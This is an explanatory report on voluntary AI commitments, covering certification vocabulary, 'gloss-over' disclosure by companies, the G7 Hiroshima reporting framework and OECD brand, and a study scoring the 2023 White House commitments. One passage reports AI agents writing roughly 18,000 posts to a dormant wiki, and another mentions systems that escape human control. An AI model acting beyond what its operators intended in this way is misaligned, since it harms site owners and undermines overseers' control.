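# From voluntary AI commitments to charters, labels and certificates, and how companies report on their promises

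## How a promise about AI becomes a charter, a label or a certificate

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise, not required by law, about how a company builds, tests or sells artificial intelligence. Governments began to collect such promises in 2023, when the White House obtained a set of eight from 15 companies and the G7 group of large economies published a voluntary code of conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

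Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has kept a voluntary promise about AI. Governments, standards bodies and private groups have therefore tried to back some of these promises with a list of members, a badge, a certificate or an outside audit. The everyday names for these arrangements overlap, but the arrangements differ a good deal in how much a company has to prove.

### The basic terms

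A signatory is a company that signs a shared commitment. A charter is a shared text that organisations sign to be listed as members, and it may or may not set conditions for joining and removal. A label is a mark that a company displays to show outsiders that it, or its product, belongs to a scheme or meets the scheme's criteria. Belonging to a scheme is very different from meeting its criteria, but the label can look the same in both cases.

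Certification has a stricter meaning. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations share, classifies checks by who carries them out. A first-party check comes from the organisation that makes the product, or from a consultant working under its control. A second-party check comes from a buyer or user, and a third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. A company's own attestation that it meets the requirements is called a declaration, and only a third party's attestation counts as certification.

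Accreditation applies the same kind of attestation to certifiers. An accreditation body examines a certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that the international networks of accreditation bodies, which let one country rely on another's certificates, must extend their work to AI. One of the two networks it names, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), closed on 1 January 2026, and the archived page of IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

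| | Who checks | What they check | What a company loses by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody by default; researchers and journalists if they choose to | Mostly what the company has published | Reputation |
| Charter | The keeper of the list, if the rules provide for it | The signature, and sometimes a report | Its place on the list, if the rules allow removal |
| Label | The scheme's owner, an outside auditor or the company itself | Membership, or the scheme's criteria | The right to display the mark |
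| Certification | A body independent of the company | Evidence against stated criteria, within a stated scope | The certificate and any benefit that depends on it |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The certifier's competence and impartiality | The certifier, rather than the AI company, loses its recognition |

Labels are hard to classify. In research for Microsoft, RAND Europe grouped them with certificates and seals as tools that generally involve an audit against criteria, and put codes of conduct in a separate category of statements of principle. The word "generally" leaves room for a label that a company awards to itself. EU law now forbids this for environmental and social claims. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, a trader may show a sustainability label only if it was established by a public authority or is based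 on a certification scheme. Whoever monitors compliance with the scheme must be independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader. The rule would probably not cover a badge for AI safety testing.

### From a principle to a mark

Larkfield, an invented developer, has signed a charter containing the words "test models before release". Before anyone can check whether Larkfield has kept this promise, someone has to turn those words into indicators, which are questions specific enough to answer yes or no.

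The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* describes this work in four levels. The top level is a value, such as sustainability. Criteria define when the value is met, indicators monitor the criteria, and observables are what can be measured or recorded. In the group's example, residents who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but they disagree about the right phosphate level because less phosphate is better for the drinkers than for the fish. People with different interests therefore have to negotiate the indicator, since they cannot deduce it from the value.

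The same thing happens with testing. The White House commitments included one on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, drew three indicators from its wording:

- whether the company tests its models internally;
- whether it draws on independent experts;
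- whether the tests cover the risks that the commitment lists, which run from biological, chemical and radiological weapons through cyberattack, tool use and self-replication to bias and discrimination.

The commitment doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The drafters of Larkfield's charter could add a fourth question, whether testing was finished before release and covered the version customers received, and a fifth, whether someone with the power to delay the launch read the results. Each addition makes the promise harder to keep, and a scheme without them could still be described as requiring tests before release.

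Next the scheme has to name the evidence for each indicator. For internal tests, this might be dated reports that identify the model version. For outside tests, it might be the contract and the testers' own findings. A table matching each listed risk to its tests would show coverage, and release records would show the timing. The choice of evidence can change the answer. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. They gave Amazon the point for internal red-teaming because it described its staff's manual testing. Adobe also described internal red-teaming but didn't get the point because it left unclear which risks the testing covered. A zero under this rule means that the scorers didn't find enough public evidence. The tests may still have taken place, and a certifier with access to internal files might have answered yes.

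Then someone examines the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. An auditor can verify Larkfield's claim that outside experts tested its model before launch by reading the contract and comparing the dates. Judging whether the tests were any good requires evaluation, which takes far more skill and access. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out material deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

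If the evidence is sufficient, the certifier grants the mark. ISO/IEC distinguish between the decision that the requirements are met and the attestation, which is the statement announcing that decision. Every attestation has a scope. Larkfield's might cover version 3 of one model, four indicators and tests completed by 1 March, though little of this would fit on a badge. The attestation is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

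The last step is to keep the mark accurate over time. The standard defines surveillance as repeating the checks to keep the statement valid, suspension as temporarily restricting the statement, and withdrawal as revoking it. This step is unusually hard for AI because developers change their products so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Suppose that Larkfield releases version 4 in June without outside testing. A working scheme would suspend the mark or limit it to version 3. Without such a procedure, Larkfield would still display a mark that it earned with a product it may no longer sell.

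Many promises never reach this stage. In the White House case, the government stopped at the principles, and academics later wrote the indicators.

### Gloss-over disclosure

When a scheme relies on companies to report about themselves, they can play down the promises they don't keep, and critics noticed this weakness early. The G7 code asks developers to give priority to the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis and global health. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Albert Sanchez-Graells doubted that most developers could show that they do this. He asked what the principle was for if companies could "gloss over" it in later disclosures under some system of commitment, chartering or labelling.

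A gloss-over disclosure is a report on commitments that passes over an unmet or inconvenient one by silence, vagueness or a change of subject. Every sentence in it may be true, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing the report with the original promises. By contrast, if Larkfield falsely writes that outside experts tested version 4, a single document can refute the claim. Gloss-over disclosure is a form of selective disclosure, in which a company publishes favourable facts and withholds unfavourable ones, so that true statements give a false picture. It differs from other forms because the company has already agreed to a list of commitments, which readers can use to identify what the report leaves out.

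The usual forms, with Larkfield as the culprit each time:

- Silence on an item. The charter has ten commitments and the annual report has eight headings. Outside testing is not among them.
- Vague wording. "We work with a wide range of experts throughout development." The sentence identifies no expert, model or date.
- A narrowed scope. The promise covered every major release. The report announces that all models in the business range went through outside testing, and the consumer chatbot does not belong to the business range.
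- A policy offered as proof of practice. "Our policy requires red-teaming before every launch." The policy exists, but readers cannot learn whether anyone followed it in March.
- Late publication. The model comes out in March and a full, accurate test report follows in September, after customers have built their products on it.
- Quiet rewriting of the promise. In January the company's website promised tests "before release". By July the wording is "around release", with no note of the change, and the annual report finds full compliance with the current text.

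Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Wang and colleagues found that Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws through a bug bounty programme, which pays them for their finds, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Amazon reported that it used red-teaming but left out the results. Meta counted its public documents on model capabilities and limits as fulfilling the promise to share information, while the scorers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Each case resembles a form on the list, but none proves an intention to mislead, and Meta's reading is at least arguable, given how loosely the White House had worded the commitment.

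Companies can legitimately leave some details out of their reports. For example, a company may have good security reasons to say little about how it guards its model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model. It can still name the item and say that it is withholding the details, which is enough to avoid glossing over it.

### How true reporting can mislead by numbers

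Suppose Larkfield reports fully and truthfully on eight of its ten commitments. Its coverage by count is 80%, which would look respectable. The two commitments it doesn't report on are outside testing before release and protecting model weights from theft.

Suppose a panel divides 100 points among the ten commitments according to the harm a breach could do. It gives 25 points to each of the two that Larkfield's report omits and divides the other 50 equally among the remaining eight, at 6.25 each. Larkfield's coverage by weight is then 8 × 6.25, or 50%, even though the same report covers eight of the ten commitments.

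The gap between the two figures serves as a measure of selective disclosure:

gap = share of items reported − share of total weight reported

For Larkfield, the difference is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Marquis and Toffel applied the same subtraction to corporate environmental reports in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. In their example, a railway company discloses 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage.

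The weights are a matter of judgement. Environmental researchers can use published estimates of what a tonne of a given pollutant costs society, but no comparable estimates exist for frontier AI, whose risks Brundage and colleagues describe as novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. If the panel had given the two missing items 15 points each, Larkfield's weighted coverage would be 70%. At 10 points each, it would be 80%, the same as the plain count. The plain count is no more neutral, since it assumes that all ten commitments matter equally. A careful assessor would publish the weights and show how the result changes under other plausible ones.

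Both percentages also measure only reporting, so Larkfield's coverage by count would still be 80% if it admitted breaking five of the eight commitments it reports on.

### Why companies sign and governments accept

Companies sign mainly because they want people to trust them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for certification, applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and a careful developer cannot charge more for its care. Investors have the same problem. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small,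 but it suggests a demand for a visible sign of quality. A strict certificate would meet that demand, but so would an easily earned badge, for a while, if buyers mistook it for a strict one.

Governments accept promises partly because they have nothing else ready. The G7 leaders presented their principles as guidance while governments worked out more lasting rules, and the White House commitments were meant to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force. According to Wang and colleagues, voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of reaching a goal, let them pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and can apply across countries with different legal systems. RAND Europe adds that labels and codes can serve as a benchmark from which an industry-wide standard may develop.

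The case against voluntary commitments is that a promise without a penalty or a monitor is easy to break. A company can sign and do nothing, do only part of the work, or do it in ways that nobody can verify, and Wang and colleagues warn that the signature alone can give the illusion of significant action. Adding more schemes does not solve this, and RAND Europe found that the sheer number of initiatives could itself reduce trust. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a firm that documents its system's weaknesses also reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids that risk. Where nobody checks the reports, the most honest signatory therefore takes the greatest risk, and it is safer to play down problems.

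## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and the brand run by the OECD

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders started a joint effort on AI called the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP. On 30 October that year, they published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 matching actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Over the next 15 months, officials turned the code into a questionnaire and created a brand for the organisations that answer it.

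The G7 principles cover risk assessment before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, public reports on what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, governance policies, security, ways to identify AI-generated content, safety research, AI for the world's greatest challenges, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Much of the wording is open to interpretation. Under Principle 4, developers should "work towards" responsible sharing of information about incidents, and share it "as appropriate". Under Principle 9, they should give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, global health and education, in support of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

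### The objection to principle 9

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells singled out principle 9 as soon as the text appeared. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that it was a general aspiration and could hardly count as a principle of AI regulation. He wrote that most developers of generative AI, or of AI tied to social media, could show that they followed it only by claiming that their systems are "general purpose" or "dual use", a justification he found unpalatable because it was so general.

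This left the G7 with two bad options. If it took principle 9 seriously, companies that could not meet it might reject the other ten too. If it let companies gloss over principle 9 in later disclosures, the principle would serve little purpose. He thought principle 9 was a purely political aspiration and that the G7 might have done better to leave it out.

He would have cut much else. In his view, principle 10, on technical standards, covers something companies are already willing to do, and principle 11 presents a legal requirement as a noble commitment. Principles 1, 2 and 5 are all about managing risk. His shorter list has five items: risk management, transparency, the exchange of information on incidents, security, and the marking of AI-generated content. Because he keeps incident reporting but drops principle 9, it is useful to compare what companies later wrote about the two.

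### From a pilot to a brand

In March 2024 the G7's ministers, meeting in Trento, committed to finding ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. They turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that had already issued its own AI principles. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD Pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. The organisations included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

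The G7 released that summary on 15 October 2024, along with a list of work for the rest of the year. The OECD would compare the questionnaire with existing ones to avoid duplication, build an online form, and propose a brand to identify the organisations that take part.

Some of the companies that would answer the questions also helped shape them. In *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the OECD names a task force that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, alongside research bodies and the non-profit SaferAI.

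The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), 13 companies had pledged to complete it by then. The first deadline was 15 April, and the OECD published the first 19 reports later that month.

The OECD's figures for that first round differ. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, a 2025 paper analysed all 25 reports from the initial round, but the paper, published in September, covers 20 organisations. In the OECD's database, 20 of the year's reports are dated up to the end of May. The other five, including Amazon's and Hitachi's, arrived between October and December, too late for the analysis.

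### How an organisation earns the brand, and how it could lose it

Under the OECD rules, an organisation joins the HAIP brand by committing to the code and answering every question in the form. It must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must also attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and report again at least every 12 months. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a declaration, because only the organisation itself vouches for its answers.

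The OECD's staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but under the rules they will not assess or verify the substance of a report.

The brand's emblem combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's and roots in the shape of a neural network. In *HAIP Brand* the OECD presents it as a global commitment to transparency, accountability and trustworthy practices, but under the rules a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the code. OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea qualify on the same terms. Strictly read, the brand shows a customer that an organisation filled in the form and promised that its answers were true.

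An organisation can lose its place on any of four grounds:

- it turns out not to be based in an eligible country;
- it has not reported for more than a year;
- it fails to answer a request for further information in time;
- it acted out of line with its own report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The last ground gives the brand some force in principle, because a company's public answers could be used against it. But the OECD names no investigator and sets out no complaints procedure, so a journalist, researcher or former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy. The rule also makes specific answers riskier than vague ones. A company that reports publishing every serious incident within 30 days could lose its listing by missing the deadline once, but it would be hard to show that a company's claim to share incidents "when appropriate" was false.

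Because organisations must answer every question, they cannot use the simplest kind of gloss-over disclosure, which is silence. Every listed organisation therefore covers 100% of the form, if coverage is measured by counting answers. It can still avoid a subject by answering vaguely, answering a different question or sending the reader elsewhere.

### What three developers wrote

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filed reports in April 2025. Section 7 of the questionnaire has four questions on principle 9, covering research into the benefits of AI, education about AI, projects that support the UN goals, and work with civil society on the world's greatest challenges. Three questions in section 4 cover whether the company keeps internal records of its response to incidents, how it shares information about incidents and misuse, and whether it reports them publicly.

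Google gave the fullest account of its work under principle 9. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures, and reports that more than two million researchers in over 190 countries use it. It also describes Flood Hub, which gives flood warnings up to seven days ahead in over 80 countries, and a $25 million open call for organisations using AI towards the UN goals. These examples cover health and climate, and a reader could check most of them.

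OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is just as concrete in its answer on civil society. It names a group in India that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 for hospital paperwork, a farming assistant in 12 Indian states, and a learning app on trial in ten Kenyan schools. The company had much less to offer on environmental benefits. It referred readers to an earlier answer about reducing economic and environmental risks, which discusses only economic and social research. The wording of the earlier question, "socio-economic and/or environmental", made it easy to leave out the environment.

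Nearly every answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), including all four in section 7, refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Asked for examples of projects supporting the UN goals, the company named none in health, climate or education. It added only that the relevant page describes how it uses Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, to align its models with human values.

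| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and environmental benefits | Link | AI literacy site, exercises with policymakers, economic policy proposals | AlphaFold 3, largely free for scientists to use |
| Projects for the UN goals | Link, with a remark on aligning models | Named health, farming and education projects, several run by partners | Flood warnings, wildfire tracking, translation, grants |
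| Internal records of incidents | Link | Investigation logs, reviews of root causes, material for audits | General description of incident management |
| Telling outsiders about incidents | Link, and an agreement with other developers | List of channels, for use "when appropriate" | The same agreement, one example on its blog, and a status page for its cloud service |

Sanchez-Graells was therefore partly wrong about principle 9, since two of the three companies reported plenty of work under it. But the principle is about priority, and none of the three gave the share of money, staff or computing power that goes to such work. Google's answers don't show whether Flood Hub is central to its AI programme or a very small part of it. OpenAI also came close to the excuse he had predicted, writing that although it builds the technology, the real-world applications emerge from "the ingenuity of our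 users". That may well be true, but it is not specific to OpenAI, since any maker of a general-purpose model could make the same claim.

All three companies were less forthcoming about incidents. OpenAI described its internal procedure in detail, but on informing outsiders it listed possible audiences and said it balances transparency against security and confidentiality. Google and Anthropic cited an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of the three said in its answers what counts as an incident, how many it had recorded or how soon it would tell anyone. The questions didn't require this, and one repeats the G7's phrase "as appropriate".

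OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it shared information about incidents. Seventeen months later, in September 2026, the company confirmed its part in an episode in which AI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly, and promised a framework within weeks. A company can share some information about incidents without having such standards, so the earlier "yes" shows little about OpenAI's practice.

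Elsewhere in the reports, companies were most specific about activities that reflect well on them. OpenAI counted more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, speaking 45 languages, and Google named three products certified under an international standard for managing AI. They gave less detail about their training data. Google wrote one sentence referring readers to its technical documents, while OpenAI said it discloses its sources only at a high level because of trade secrets. OpenAI's answer is also general, but it tells readers that the company is withholding information, so it doesn't gloss over the omission.

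Some answers did not address the question. When asked about its part in projects on AI safety and tools for evaluating risk, OpenAI referred to an earlier answer that mostly concerns watermarks and the origin of digital content. The OECD's check for completeness would not catch this.

The form can also elicit candid answers. Asked about the caveats on its risk measurements, Microsoft says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI are still at an early stage and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. Asking directly for weaknesses probably helped. Most of the other questions are about what a company does, and companies naturally answer those with their best examples.

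### What readers made of the reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, is the OECD's own analysis of the first 20 participating organisations. In its announcement of the paper, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools. Summarising the findings, it said that approaches to risk were as diverse as the areas of concern, and it saw a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency. Participants also told the OECD that taking part had helped them internally, a benefit that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications highlights on its page about the framework.

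These findings come from self-reports by 20 organizations that volunteered to take part. They are useful for seeing which practices companies are willing to describe, but are much weaker evidence that the practices work or that companies outside the group follow them.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, were more critical. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, 110 survey responses and the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to outside material, and about a third answered some questions by referring back to earlier answers. Most answers in the reports were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations seldom separated what they already did from what they planned, and they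 described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results.

They also found that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more, and refer readers to documents they manage themselves. Anthropic's report fits that description. Linking makes it easier for a company that answers many such questionnaires to keep its answers accurate, because it can update one set of pages instead of ten. But the company can edit a linked page at any time, so a reader in 2027 who follows a link from a 2025 report may find an answer to a promise that has since changed. Bogen and colleagues therefore want companies to answer inside the form, even if that means copying text from their websites.

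They partly blame the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organisation do X?" and can be answered with a yes and a paragraph describing policy. They suggest more specific questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations. They also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The framework would remain voluntary, but readers could tell which claims had been checked.

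It is less clear who reads the reports. Bogen and colleagues see possible uses for business customers choosing a supplier, for researchers and for policymakers, but about half of their survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. A brand that few buyers recognise gives companies little reason to write a better report than their rivals. Companies may also not want their reports compared more closely. Bogen and colleagues summarise interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

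### Business and its critics

Business at OECD (BIAC) represents companies in the OECD's work. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first deadline, calls the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance of AI. BIAC stresses that companies share information voluntarily and at their own discretion, and it expects a common format to make their measures against risk easier to compare. The first round gave limited support to that expectation, in large part because companies could choose what to report. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, 13 described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two of these reports might therefore be comparing a corporate policy with a product.

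The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, wants binding rules. Its page *Hiroshima AI Process* reproduces a June 2025 statement by CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg. They welcomed the process as "critical progress" and the first reports as a meaningful step. But they argued that voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. They also called for red lines against AI systems that violate human rights and a duty to terminate systems that escape human control.

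CAIDP makes this case as a participant in the process. In October 2025 Japan's government announced that the group had joined the Partners' Community, a body of organisations that support HAIP, alongside companies such as Anthropic and Adobe. Its complaint is about what governments do next, so better answers to the questionnaire would not resolve it. BIAC and CAIDP could both be right about the reports, because a shared format can make good practice easier to copy without giving a person harmed by an AI system any new right to enforce.

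### The second version and participation in late 2026

In December 2025 the G7's ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. After a pilot in seven countries, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting form in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new form is simpler, and it separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. As with the first version, companies helped to write it. Microsoft said it worked in the OECD-led task force behind the revision, IT Brief Australia reported.

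The revision addresses several complaints about length and relevance, but the OECD still does not verify the reports. The disclaimer above them now states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication, and repeats that the brand neither endorses an organisation nor certifies its compliance.

By 30 November 2026 the database held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations had filed again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 19 newcomers included the Canadian model developer Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP, and many others were small firms. Meta, which sat on the original task force, has no report from either year.

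When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. Six months later, only about 20 had done so, and Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis, so the others may still submit theirs.

Nine organisations from the first round, again including Amazon and SoftBank, last reported more than a year ago. The OECD's published rules would allow it to delist all nine, although when it announced version 2.0 it only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually.

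## The 2023 White House commitments and the study that scored them

The G7 code came with a questionnaire, but the White House didn't ask its signatories to report regularly, so the public had no easy way to tell whether companies were keeping the eight promises they had made in 2023. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, looked for the evidence themselves and scored every company.

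### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

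The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, both internally and with independent experts;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
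- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

It was unclear which models these promises covered. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its word. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model. The commitments then applied to companies well behind the frontier, but a company's smaller, cheaper model could still fall outside them, even if far more people used it.

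Some of the promises were also vague. Companies would "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing privacy and protecting children. They would work with governments and academics "as appropriate". Their reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities only where disclosure was responsible.

The September fact sheet was firmer than the detailed commitment on at least one point. It said companies would test their systems "before their release", but in the detailed commitment they promised red-teaming "for all major public releases" without specifying when.

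The White House attached no penalty to failure, and whether consumer law could hold a company to such a promise is a separate question.

### From eight commitments to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the White House text. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators, and the one on rewards for outsiders has two. They gave each of the 16 companies one point or none on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

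The researchers counted only evidence that each company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish.

The researchers started with each company's blog posts, technical papers, model cards and policies. Then they ran a scripted search for every pair of company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the links it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model built in-house, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

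Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, with a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks, though the researchers call it substantial. They plausibly attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which would cause the same trouble for any later assessor.

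### One indicator, two companies

One of the two indicators on rewards for outsiders measures whether a company includes its AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme. Under the full scoring criteria, the company must have expanded the programme to AI, for instance by adding parts of its flagship model or new categories of flaws.

Adobe's flagship was Firefly Image 3, an image generator. The company had announced that its bounty programme now covered Firefly and Content Credentials, its system for labelling where an image came from. Adobe received the point because the announcement named the AI product.

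Apple had also expanded its bounty programme, adding Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which it processes AI requests that it wants to keep private. The researchers gave Apple no point because they decided that this did not cover its AI systems. Apple could fairly object that servers built to run AI are part of an AI system, but the commitment specifically mentions "unsafe behaviors", and someone who found a way to make Apple's language model produce dangerous instructions would have had no clear invitation to report it.

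The second indicator is whether the company has set up a separate bounty, contest or prize for AI. Adobe failed this one and scored 50% because it had only extended its existing programme. But the White House text said companies would set up new rewards "or" include AI in the programmes they already had, so Adobe had done what it promised.

The same thing happened to Amazon, Google and Meta. Conversely, Inflection set up a new bounty but lost a point because it had no older one to extend. Eight of the 16 companies would have kept this commitment in full if either option were enough. The average was 34.4% under the study's method.

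### The results

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%, scoring 256 of the 480 points in total. The published paper gives this figure in its results, but its abstract gives 54% and an earlier version gave 52%. The paper's text also lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, but its averages are consistent only with the higher scores in the table.

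No company met all 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25. It did not earn the point for detecting insider threats, for example. It also missed the one for reporting appropriate uses, because its policies listed only what users must not do.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. They averaged 64% on public reporting, 55% on societal research, 53% on sharing information, and about 35% on both red-teaming and addressing society's greatest challenges. All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, which also helps market the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

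The companies scored worst on securing model weights, for which the published paper gives two averages. The headline average is 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, including Palantir. The detailed scores give Palantir full marks by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

Either figure is low, but this is weak evidence that the weights were badly protected, because companies have security reasons to say little about their defences. The promise also covered only unreleased weights, so Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had less to protect after releasing a model. Wang and colleagues reply that companies could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators. Anthropic had disclosed a programme against insider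 risk, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described how they restrict access.

Other companies besides Palantir also earned points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 14 companies with full scores for marking content got them because their flagship models produced no audio or images. Amazon got one such point for audio. Altogether, companies earned 36 of the 256 points by default in this way, including half of Palantir's 14. Leaving those 36 cases out of the calculation would lower the average from just above half to 49.5%.

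### Why the early signatories scored higher

The July 2023 group averaged 24 points more than the September group. Time is a poor explanation for the gap, because the September signatories had only about two months less to publish their evidence, and both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first group's businesses better. This seems right, because the administration began with companies that mostly built large general-purpose models, then offered nearly the same text to a chipmaker, a data-labelling company and a seller of office software.

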